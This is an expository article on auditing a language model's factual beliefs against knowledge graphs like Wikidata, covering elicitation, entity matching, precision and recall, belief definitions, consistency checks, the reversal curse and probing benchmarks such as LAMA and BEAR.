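# Auditing a language model's factual beliefs against explicit knowledge bases

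## How the audit works, from question to verdict

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The models behind today's chatbots can answer questions about rivers, treaties and film casts without looking anything up, so they hold many factual beliefs, some true and some false. No developer has a list of these beliefs. An auditor prompts the model for them and compares its answers with an explicit knowledge base, a store of facts that anyone can look up one at a time.

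### Facts in weights

During training, an algorithm runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Sentences about the capital of France tend to continue with "Paris", so training adjusts the weights to make "Paris" likely there. The association is spread over many weights that also affect many other predictions, rather than stored as a separate entry for France.

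Reading the weights therefore yields no list of facts. *Epistemic Twins* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing methods, whether test questions or attempts to trace an output back to particular weights, find only what the researcher already thought to look for.

It is also unclear what would count as an entry in such a list. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) reports prompting GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, for the birthplace of the mathematician Alan Turing. The model gave London a probability of 83%. For the citizenship of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, it gave France 67%, Canada 26% and the United States very little, although LeCun is a citizen of both France and the United States. Every possible completion gets some probability, so someone has to decide how high the probability must be to count as a commitment rather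 than a guess.

### Facts in a graph

A knowledge graph is a curated collection of facts about identified entities. Wikidata, the main example here, is a sister project of Wikipedia that volunteers and import programs edit together, and in October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Library Carpentry's *What is Wikidata?*, a course for librarians, walks through a typical page. At the top stand a label, a short description, any aliases, and an identifier made of the letter Q and a number. Below come the statements. Wikidata's own documentation likes to use the novelist Douglas Adams as its specimen, and Wiki Education's *Statements and qualifiers* takes this statement from the Adams page:

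| | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Douglas Adams | educated at | St John's College |
| Identifier | Q42 | P69 | Q691283 |

Such a unit is a triple of subject, relation and object. Editors can add qualifiers (when Adams attended, which degree he took) and source references.

Identifiers matter because different entities can share a label. Wikidata has two entries labeled "Elvis Presley", one for the singer (Q303) and one for an album (Q610926), and only the number and the description tell them apart. Relations also have numbers, along with rules about their values. The value of "official website" must be a web address, and "capital" normally takes a single value, so adding a second triggers a warning. The relations and their rules make up the graph's schema, which limits what the graph can express. For example, Razniewski and colleagues noted in 2021 that none of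 the major knowledge bases had a relation for "worked with colleague".

### Four steps

An audit runs from elicitation through matching and comparison to interpretation.

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a model to state or reveal a factual commitment. The auditor can ask a direct question, leave a blank for the model to fill, or make an open request. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), a benchmark covering 20 models, uses open requests. Its standard prompt tells the model to return all the facts it knows about a subject as triples, or an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.

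Next, the auditor has to find the graph entries that the model's words refer to. For entities, this is called entity linking, and names alone are a poor guide. Munich is a city in the triple (Europe, has major city, Munich) but a film in (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich). Both examples come from *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), which describes an extracted knowledge base, meaning a collection of triples, true and false, that a language model produced. One entity can also have many names, and 128 different labels in that collection refer to the United States. Relations need matching too, because a model without a fixed schema makes up its own, and GPTKB 2.0 still had 207,633 of them after merging. Sometimes no matching entry exists. Of 1,000 entities that Hu and colleagues sampled, 36.8% had no Wikidata entry.

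Poor matching can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Hu and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 triples against evidence from the web. Given a description of each subject, the judge rated 92.8% of the triples true and 0.5% false. Without the descriptions, it rated 80.0% true and 7.7% false. The results differed because the judge could not tell what some of the triples were about, not because the audited model's statements had become less accurate.

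Requiring the model's answer to match the knowledge base's entry by string, or even by identifier, is too strict. If a model gives London as Turing's birthplace and Wikidata has Maida Vale, both are right, because Maida Vale is a district of London. Many auditors therefore use a judge model, a language model that assesses whether evidence supports a statement. Giordano and Razniewski's judge assigns one of three labels: the evidence entails the triple, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Their evidence comes from web texts and Wikipedia articles rather than a graph, but the same logic applies to a graph. When they checked the judge against human ratings on 200 triples, its labels matched about 80% of the time, so the judge itself could introduce considerable error into an audit.

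The auditor then interprets the comparison to reach a verdict. A mismatch may come from a false belief, but it can also come from an outdated or mistaken graph entry, a wrong link, or a misread prompt. If the graph has no entry for a claim, the verdict depends on whether the auditor treats the claim as false (the closed-world assumption) or unknown (the open-world assumption).

### Two directions

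An auditor can take a triple from the knowledge graph, such as (France, capital, Paris), hide the object and check whether the model supplies it. Repeating this over many triples measures recall. To measure precision, the auditor instead collects the model's statements about France and looks up each one in the graph.

Recall = reference facts that the model states ÷ all reference facts

Precision = model statements that are right ÷ all model statements

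In practice "right" in the second formula means "supported by the reference", and the two can come apart.

The graph-first direction is easy to score because the auditor has the correct object, including its identifier, before asking. But it can only test facts in the graph, so it misses false beliefs about anything that no editor entered or no test designer picked. Giordano and Razniewski call this availability bias. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) gives an example of what the other direction can find. When GPT-6-Luna was allowed to write out its beliefs about San Francisco, it placed the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid, a skyscraper there, near the base, although they are at the top. A test designer would probably not have thought to ask about the wings.

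Model-first auditing has two limitations that come with this reach. Many statements have no counterpart in the graph, so a lookup can neither confirm nor refute them. The statements a model produces also give only a lower bound on its beliefs, as Giordano and colleagues point out, because a different prompt may elicit more. Recall from an open request therefore measures something different from recall from direct questions, and will usually be lower.

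### Six triples about Alan Turing

Turing is a convenient test case because both sides of the comparison are public. The model side is GPTKB's *Alan Mathison Turing*, a page of 70 statements. Version 1.5 of the site's GPTKB collection comes entirely from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. The conflict in the table instead uses an older model-written entry on the same site, GPTKB's *Alan Turing*. The graph side is Wikidata entry Q7251, which other sites republish. The profile *Alan Turing* on Entity Facts lists his schools and fields of work, and literarybibliography.eu's *Alan Turing* lists his parents.

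| Relation | Model's object | Wikidata's object | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| place of death | Wilmslow, Cheshire | Wilmslow | agreement |
| parent (Wikidata: mother) | Ethel Sara Stoney | Ethel Sara Stoney | agreement, once the relations match |
| spouse | Joan Clarke (older entry) | "no value" | conflict |
| field of work | mathematical biology | not listed | statement missing from the graph |
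| educated at | not stated | Sherborne School | fact missing from the model's output |
| known for | Technical Machine | nothing that fits | name that cannot be matched |

The conflict is unambiguous because Wikidata lets editors record that a value does not exist, and Razniewski and colleagues found such a statement under Turing's "spouse". Turing and Clarke got engaged but never married. The older entry also records the engagement, under a different relation, so it contains both the true statement and a distorted version of it. GPT-4.1's entry gives "none" for spouse, which matches Wikidata.

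GPT-4.1's statement that Turing worked in mathematical biology is true, although Wikidata doesn't list it among his fields. He wrote a well-known paper on how patterns form in living things. GPT-4.1 also left Sherborne School, which is in Wikidata, out of its 70 statements. It might well name the school if asked directly, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the fact.

"Technical Machine" is the odd one. It may be a garbled "Turing machine". A Technical Machine is an item in the Pokémon games, and both names shorten to TM, so perhaps one stage of the extraction expanded the abbreviation wrongly. This is a guess, but if it is right, an auditor who scored the triple as a false belief would be blaming the model for an error in the procedure.

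The same entry shows how far precision and recall can diverge, and how much they depend on choices in the earlier steps. For schooling, GPT-4.1 names Princeton and King's College, Cambridge. Wikidata has both, plus Sherborne and a primary school, so precision is 2 out of 2 and recall is 2 out of 4. For fields of work, each side lists five and they share four, which gives 80% on both measures. The model's unmatched field is mathematical biology, which is correct. Wikidata's is cryptanalysis, which the model covers elsewhere by listing "breaking the Enigma code" among the things Turing is known for. A generous judge who could use outside evidence and read all 70 statements together could raise both scores to 100%.

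### From replacing graphs to checking models

Researchers first compared language models with knowledge bases to see whether the models could replace them. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) noted that one can find Dante's birthplace by querying a knowledge base for X in (Dante, born-in, X) or by having a language model fill in the blank in "Dante was born in ___". They proposed that a model knows a fact if it can fill in the blank correctly, and the results of their test, LAMA, were good enough to take the idea of replacement seriously. The idea was attractive because a language model needs no schema or human annotators and accepts any question.

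Razniewski and colleagues argued in 2021 that models could not replace explicit knowledge bases but could help people curate them. They based part of their case on GPT-3's mistakes. It completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with "Warrington", and when prompted for his awards, it ranked the Turing Award first, which is named after him and which he never won. They tentatively traced "Warrington" to reports of a memorial plaque on Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace. In their view, such errors arise systematically from words that often occur together, and a model cannot separate a fact from a correlation.

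The other part concerned upkeep. An editor who finds a wrong entry in Wikidata can check its source and correct it, but nobody could do the same for "Warrington", because the model's answer had no source and there was no entry to edit. It was also impossible to list everything the model held. For a relation with many objects, such as the 73 people who had then won the Turing Award, one would have to go far down the model's ranking, where true and false names were mixed together, without knowing where to stop.

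They acknowledged that models can cover a broader range of facts than knowledge graphs. GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues, though no major graph had a relation for colleagues. They therefore suggested using a model as a second opinion before adding a claim such as (Leonardo da Vinci, has won, Turing Award) to a graph. The model would rate how likely the claim is, and a claim with weak support would be rejected.

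Some of this is out of date. GPT-4.1's entry for Turing lists Wilmslow as his place of death and does not list a Turing Award, though the older GPTKB entry still does. The objection that nobody can list a model's contents is also weaker now that researchers have extracted 100 million triples from a single model, although such a collection is never complete. The points about sources and repair have held up better and are a reason to want an outside check.

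An audit uses the knowledge graph to check the model, the reverse of using the model as a second opinion on the graph. The check is not fully independent, because models train on Wikipedia and many other sources that feed Wikidata, so the model and the graph may share mistakes. Still, a graph entry has an identifier, an edit history and often a source, so when the two disagree, a person can trace at least where the graph's claim came from. The remaining questions are how much of what a model believes an existing graph can check, and whether the errors it catches are the ones that matter to the people who oversee the model.

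## When a model's answer counts as a belief

Comparing GPT-4.1's Turing entry with Wikidata means treating each of the entry's 70 statements as a belief of the model. This is a large assumption, because a model gives some answer to almost any prompt, and that answer may be a guess, repeat part of the question, or result from an error in the extraction procedure.

Under the least demanding test, from Petroni and colleagues, a model knows a fact if it fills in a blank correctly. An auditor who also wants to find false beliefs would count whatever the model fills in as a belief, correct or not. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) use a simple example to argue against relying on one answer. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Under a one-answer test, what the model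 believes would then depend on which sentence the auditor picked.

They also asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, a series of questions. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have hair or fur, and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Read literally, these answers contradict each other. It is less clear whether they show that the model doesn't really believe platypuses are mammals. Plenty of people who know what a platypus is would also say no to "Do mammals lay eggs?" because they would take it as a question about mammals in general.

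### Definitions of knowledge and belief

Fierro and colleagues translate five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on a language model. They start from belief. A model believes a proposition p if it has high confidence in p relative to the alternatives, for example in Berlin relative to Hamburg and Munich. A stricter version, which they call belief+, has three conditions:

1. The model believes p.
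2. It believes every proposition that follows from p.
3. It believes nothing that implies p is false.

The platypus answers fail condition 3. The table gives the five definitions and how philosophers and computer scientists reacted to them in a survey of 105 people.

| Definition | The model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true and the model believes+ p | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
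| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and someone can trace a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | the model probably has true beliefs about p and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

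The survey question on true belief left out the requirement about consequences, so the first row doesn't measure support for the strict version. Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models know something now, and 24% thought that models could know things in theory. Among the computer scientists, the figures were 34% and 55%.

Much of this disagreement is about what turns a belief into knowledge, a question an auditor can leave open. The audit should find false beliefs as well as true ones, so an answer doesn't have to be true to count as a belief. Belief+ is closer to what the auditor needs, but no person or model fully satisfies it, because any proposition has endlessly many consequences. The auditor can check only a sample of them, and has to choose the sample and decide how much inconsistency to tolerate.

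### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for attributing beliefs to a model. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein designed these standards for representations inside the model and doubt that behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs, but an auditor can apply a rough counterpart of each to the model's answers.

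Although an audit aims to find errors, asking for accuracy on easy questions helps test the elicitation procedure. An interpreter of an unknown language starts with whether it is raining, because the speaker is almost certainly right about that, and leaves topics such as monetary policy for later. An auditor could likewise try the procedure on a few hundred settled facts, such as the capitals of large countries. If it turns up many false "beliefs" there, the procedure is more likely to be at fault than the model.

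To test coherence, the auditor can ask for the same fact in several wordings, then ask about its negation and about a sentence that combines it with another fact. Negation is a hard test. Some early classifiers that used a model's internal activations to label sentences as true or false fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences.

Uniformity requires one method to work across subjects. An auditor can choose the prompts and scoring threshold using geography questions, then test them unchanged on questions about films or biographies whose answers are also known. Without this check, there is little reason to trust the method on questions nobody can already answer.

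A model uses a belief when it draws on that belief to do something else. If a model gives Wilmslow as Turing's place of death, the auditor can ask, without mentioning Wilmslow, which county's newspapers from 1954 to search for reports of the death. An answer of Cheshire is only modest evidence that the model draws on the belief beyond the original question, because it may have learned the county separately.

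### Does one belief lie behind many answers?

If a model has a belief about something, its answers to different questions about it should be consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models with 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments in which either of two groups might have the higher average. For each case, they used three prompts to ask how likely the event was and 13 to ask for a decision, such as whether to take a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. To maximize the expected score, one should take that bet when the probability is above one third.

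Smolin and Wilder give each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and tie every yes-or-no decision j to it:

log-odds of "yes" to prompt j = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> × log-odds of z, with β<sub>j</sub> > 0

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Each prompt j has its own constants α<sub>j</sub> and β<sub>j</sub>, which are the same for all cases. Because β<sub>j</sub> is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. After the constants were fitted on some cases, z for a new case was inferred from one group of answers and used to predict the remaining answers.

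For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Replacing z with two numbers did not detectably improve the predictions. A single plain request for a probability was enough to recover over 90% of the predictive performance in the best models. Weaker models were much less predictable.

This is good evidence that it is useful to describe strong models as having beliefs, at least for judgments under uncertainty. However, the prompt contained the information about the patient or the game, and a model that reasons coherently about a patient it has just read about may still be erratic in retrieving a fact from its weights. Even in these cases, the beliefs were not entirely fixed. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences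 in the reasoning they had written beforehand. An auditor who samples one answer may therefore record a belief that the model holds only in that conversation.

The prompt can also affect which answer a model favors on a stored fact. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of France?", sometimes after a false claim that it is New York. They measured how easily each answer could be decoded from the model's activations as it reasoned, and subtracted the false answer's score from the true one's. Without the claim, the median difference was 0.45 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.61 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. With it, the median fell to 0.21 for Llama and −0.35 for Gemma, so Gemma typically favored the false answer. Amplifying one answer inside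 these models, on such questions and on a pronoun task, shifted the final choice in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

So these representations help produce the answer. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" for whatever guides a particular response, and say it need not be what the model holds true. Gemma's answer may follow the user's premise even though its stored fact about Paris is intact. To check the stored fact, an auditor needs prompts that don't suggest an answer.

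Evidence on stored facts is less favorable to the idea of one belief behind many answers. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, blanks to fill in, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model kept one shared entry for a fact, then the fact should be available in a given format as soon as the model can retrieve it in some other format and has learned to handle the given one:

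E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, any other format), E(t))

E(f, t) is the first version of the model that reliably retrieves fact f in format t, and E(t) is the first that can handle the format. The prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 pairs of fact and format, and in 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. These failures include facts that the model did retrieve, but later than predicted, so they don't mean that the finished model contradicts itself on half of what it knows.

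When a model could state a fact in its own words, it also got that fact right in another format 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the formats. When it could only recognize the fact, as in multiple choice, the range was 3% to 42%, so a correct pick from four options is weak evidence of a belief. Both ranges exclude cases where the second format was true-or-false statements.

Elhelo and colleagues then searched fully trained models for small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set for countries' official languages cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy changed by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. Models that could reason before answering lost less accuracy, apparently because the reasoning used components tied to other formats.

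The two sets of findings are compatible because Smolin and Wilder studied judgments about material in the prompt and found more coherence in stronger models, while Elhelo and colleagues studied retrieval in fairly small ones. Stronger models may well be less fragmented, but the training test requires intermediate versions of a model, which few developers publish. Until there is evidence either way, an auditor has reason to vary the format as well as the wording.

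### Rules that connect one triple to another

An auditor can test a model's coherence by asking the same question in different ways. The auditor can also use a graph's schema, because the rules for its relations determine which triples follow from others and which contradict each other.

| Rule | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric relation | (a, r, b) implies (b, r, a) | spouse, sibling |
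| Inverse relations | (a, r, b) implies (b, r⁻¹, a) | parent and child |
| Single-valued relation | (a, r, b) and (a, r, c) imply b = c | date of birth |
| Type constraint | (a, r, b) implies that a and b are of certain types | a place of birth is a place |

A test of whether a model can reverse a fact has to use the correct inverse relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid reversal. If Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice, so a model that doesn't accept "Bob's husband is Alice" has made no mistake.

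When a relation can have only one value, two different values mean that at least one is wrong. But it can be hard to decide which values count as different. A check that compares identifiers would flag London and Maida Vale as a conflict, even though Maida Vale is in London. Other relations have a single value only at a given time, so two spouses may indicate a contradiction or a remarriage.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, used type constraints to find over 4,000 family-relation triples in GPTKB 1.5, a collection elicited from GPT-4.1, that linked fictional characters to real people. For example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* has a wife, Eliza Hamilton, whom the collection describes as a historical person. This is more an entity-linking problem than a strange belief about the musical. They consider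 the "children" relation a clearer sign of inconsistency in the model, because its objects include both names and numbers. That seems too harsh, since someone can have two children and also have children called Anna and Paul. The model may be using one label for two relations without holding contradictory beliefs.

### The missing spouses

The symmetry results look worse. Among the 20 most frequent symmetric relations in GPTKB 1.5, "sibling" was the most complete, and only 23% of its triples had their mirror image in the collection. For "spouse" the figure was 16%. Ghosh and colleagues then took 100 spouse triples without a mirror image and asked GPT-4.1 again, this time for the missing direction. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, an empty answer in 13%, and a made-up answer in the remaining 78%. If those 100 triples are typical, asking again would raise the completeness of "spouse"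 from 16% to only about 24%.

The test by Ghosh and colleagues doesn't quite support their conclusion that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. A model that lists B as A's spouse but lists no spouse for B has left out the marriage without denying it. B may also be obscure, and the model may have learned of B only as the spouse of someone famous, so B's name alone may not be enough to prompt the right answer. Some reverse entries that seem to be missing may be in the collection under another name, since at least 2% of its entities are duplicates of this sort. To test whether GPT-4.1 understands that marriage is symmetric, one would ask whether B is married to A, naming both people, and include some false pairs to catch a model that always says yes.

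In 2024, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on facts in one direction often can't retrieve them in the other. After training on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", about an invented person, a model may be unable to answer who directed the film. This isn't an inherent limit of models that predict text from left to right, although many researchers took it for one. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversed questions by changing its training data.

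How a model learns to answer reversed questions matters for what counts as a belief. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model predict them. On invented celebrities, two such methods reached 86.4% and 45.0% on reversed questions. Both fell to 0% when training never hid the first name, so that the model never had to predict it. Even in successful models, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse lay far apart, as if the model had stored two separate entries. The models were small and the analysis could have missed a more complicated link between the entries, but the result fits the fragmentation that Elhelo and colleagues found across formats.

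Results from larger models suggest that wrong answers are often failures of recall rather than gaps in stored knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Reversed questions were harder when the models had to produce the answer, but not when the questions were multiple choice. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when given the preceding passage, but models of this class failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning first. With reasoning, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

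A model can store the two directions of a fact separately and still recognize the reversed fact from a list of options. On this reading, the forward entry is enough for recognition, because a model that sees Oasis among the options can start from the band and recall the Boardwalk. It can't do that when it has to come up with the band's name itself.

Failed recall therefore better explains most of the missing spouses. Where GPT-4.1 invents a name, repeating the question would show whether it is guessing or has a second belief. It is guessing if it names a different person each time, but if it names the same wrong person every time, it has a second belief, which conflicts with the first unless there was a remarriage.

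### Checking without the facts

An auditor can run all of these checks even on people who appear in no knowledge graph. Wikidata doesn't record whom they married, but it's still true that if one person is married to another, the second is married to the first. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point with a fact nobody knows, whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. A model that is confident of both answers must be wrong about one of them.

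The checks need a correct schema and a correct match between the model's relations and the schema's. In GPTKB 1.5, merging "founder" with "founder of" made founding look symmetric, as if companies also founded people. An auditor who applied that rule would look for thousands of statements that should not exist.

More importantly, coherent answers can be false. Suppose a model says that Alan Turing's spouse was Joan Clarke and that Joan Clarke's spouse was Alan Turing. These statements pass every check in the table because they mirror each other, both link one person to another, and each person has one spouse. Yet both are false, and only an outside fact, such as Wikidata's "no value" for Turing's spouse, can show this. When a check fails, it shows that something is wrong but not which statement to reject.

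### A working definition

From here on, a belief is a factual commitment that a model expresses stably across wordings and contexts, whether true or false.

To apply this, an auditor can adapt the rule that Calderon and colleagues use for knowledge. They test each fact with four questions, two in each direction, and ask each question eight times. They count the model as knowing the fact if more than half of its gradable answers to each question are correct. A test for belief checks whether the answers agree, rather than whether they are correct, and needs only the forward direction. The model believes (s, r, o) if, for every wording tried, more than half of its answers to "what is the r of s?" include o. The wordings should cover at least two formats in which the model has to produce the answer, and none should suggest an answer. The threshold of one half is a convention, and a cautious auditor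 could set it higher.

If the model can't answer in the reverse direction, the auditor records a failure of recall and keeps the belief. If it reliably gives a conflicting answer, the auditor records both beliefs. The definition thus allows a model to hold contradictory beliefs, which an audit should be able to report.

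## Asking a model about facts already in a knowledge graph

A graph-first audit turns triples already in the graph into questions for the model. LAMA, the test that Petroni and colleagues built in 2019, set the pattern for these audits. Much of what researchers have since learned about the method came from finding and fixing faults in LAMA.

### From a triple to a question

The triple (Adolphe Adam, place of death, Paris) records where a French composer died. In four steps, LAMA turns it into a question for the model and grades the answer.

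1. The researcher writes one template for the relation: "[S] died in [O]."
2. A program inserts the subject and leaves the object blank: "Adolphe Adam died in ___."
3. The model gives a probability to every word that could fill the blank. BERT-large, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words, gave Paris about 61% and London 3%.
4. The program compares the top word with the graph's object. Here they match, so the model counts as knowing the fact.

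The main part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from 41 Wikidata relations, with at most 1,000 facts per relation. Averaged over relations, BERT-large's top word was right 32.3% of the time. It did much better on capitals (74.5%), where each country matches one city, than on relations where each side can have many matches (24.3%), such as shared borders. The right word was among its top ten in about 60% of cases. Ranking measures such as mean reciprocal rank give partial credit when the right word is ranked below first.

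Some answers marked wrong were acceptable. For "English bulldog is a subclass of", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first, but the graph has "dog". For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with", it ranked India first, which is correct, but the triple being tested named Uganda.

LAMA also accepts only single-token answers. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Common words are usually one token, while rarer ones split into several. One version of BERT splits "Togo" into "To" and "go", so LAMA can't be used to test that version on any question whose answer is Togo. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) calculated in *BEAR* that this rule would exclude 32% of the names of UN member countries for that version and 88% for RoBERTa, a related model.

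### Better wordings or better guesses?

A model that fails on one template may succeed on another, so Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues tried to tighten the bound by collecting several wordings for each relation, some mined from text and some paraphrased. Accuracy on LAMA rose from 31.1% to 39.6%.

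Higher scores from the new wordings don't necessarily mean that they brought out facts the old ones had missed, because some of the best wordings expressed a different relation from the one being tested. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% on places of work, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second template did better because the cities that BERT tends to name after "was born in" happen to be common answers in that part of LAMA.

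A model can score well in this way because a few objects dominate some relations. In LAMA, 72% of the places in the "continent" relation are in Antarctica, since the sample includes many small Antarctic islands. To find out how much guessing alone can achieve, one finds the commonest object for each relation, takes its share of that relation's facts, and averages the shares:

Constant-guess baseline = average over relations of (facts with the commonest object ÷ all facts for the relation)

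Suppose a test has two relations, continents and capitals, with 100 facts each. Antarctica is the right answer to 72 of the continent questions, and no capital occurs more than once. Answering "Antarctica" to every continent question and "Paris" to every capital question would score (72% + 1%) ÷ 2 = 36.5%. On LAMA as a whole, this baseline of giving one fixed answer per relation, regardless of the subject, scores 22.0%. BERT-large scored only about ten points higher.

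Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that guessing from names can do better still. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on Wikidata facts that were not in LAMA, and it got 24.6% of LAMA right. For example, it had learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

Zhong and colleagues also tuned prompts on a network with BERT's design but random weights. This network had not been trained on any text, so it stored no facts, yet some tuned prompts still produced correct answers. Those answers must have come from regularities in the facts used for tuning. They then divided LAMA into 10,546 easy facts, which at least one of their controls could predict, and 23,493 hard ones. With the real BERT, replacing LAMA's handwritten templates with their best tuned prompts raised accuracy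 from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts, but only from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. Most of the improvement therefore looks like better guessing, although the gain on hard facts suggests that tuning also helped BERT recall some facts. Tuning also introduced errors, such as BERT placing Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

Cao and colleagues addressed the same problem by building a new test set of Wikidata facts in which every object of a relation is the right answer equally often. BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5% on the new set. Its five most frequent answers for each relation still made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers covered only 7.8% of the facts. When they hid the subject as well, leaving "___ was born in ___", BERT's answers often had much the same distribution as before.

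They concluded, fairly, that models of this type are not reliable as knowledge bases. But BERT scored about ten times the 1.7% that a constant guess would score on the balanced set, so their results don't show that it was only guessing. Clues in people's names may explain part of the difference.

### Longer answers and questions without words

BEAR, the test by Wiland and colleagues, drops the single-token rule. Instead of leaving a blank, it completes the template with each of several candidate answers and has the model score the whole sentences. For a model that writes from left to right, the score is the log-likelihood:

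log P(sentence) = sum over tokens of log P(token | all earlier tokens)

Wiland and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Uganda.

| Completed sentence | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

The highest-scoring sentence counts as the model's answer, so the model gets this fact right. If the scores are natural logarithms, the 0.9 gap between the first two makes the Kampala sentence about 2.5 times as probable as the next one.

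The BEAR dataset has 7,731 facts from 60 relations, with three templates for each relation. Each question has one right answer, and within a relation, each candidate is correct equally often. The dataset excludes names that give away the answer, such as "Apple Watch". Random choice scores 4.7%. BERT-large scored 19.9%, and the best of 22 models, Meta's Llama-2-13b from 2023, scored 66.9%.

To make the scoring fair, Wiland and colleagues left out relations that change over time, relations for which Wikidata often lists only some of the objects, and entities whose Wikipedia pages few people read. An auditor would expect many of a model's errors to involve these relations and entities. A fixed list of candidates also can't reveal a false belief that isn't on the list. A model that ranks Kampala above Thimphu as the capital of Uganda might still write "Entebbe" when it has to generate the name.

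A template may also suit one model better than another. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, avoid templates. Their prompt lists pairs that share a relation and ends with a new subject, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". A model that picks up the pattern will continue with Einstein's year of birth. They use 50 example pairs, which was enough for accuracy to stabilize in all the models they tried.

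Across four models and 12 relations, the models gave the right object 61% of the time with this method, compared with 45% for handwritten templates and 32% for mined ones. When the models only had to choose among 100 options, the figures were 78%, 71% and 50%. The method's lead over handwritten templates shrank from 16 percentage points to 7 once the form of the answer was fixed, so part of its benefit is that the examples show the model what an answer should look like.

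An auditor who takes examples from a graph needs to check first that they are true. Wu and colleagues replaced 40 of 200 pairs with invented people and saw little effect on the other answers. When they instead gave 40 real Nobel laureates false birth years, the probability of correct answers nearby dropped sharply. The pairs can also leave the relation unclear. After "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany", the answer "Berlin" fits both "capital" and "largest city".

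### Comparing an answer with what the model says anyway

If a model gives "French" a high probability as anyone's native language, then a high probability for one particular actor means little. Dong, Xu and colleagues, in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, correct for this with a ratio called KaRR. For subject s, relation r and object o:

KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) ÷ P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) ÷ P(o | r) ]

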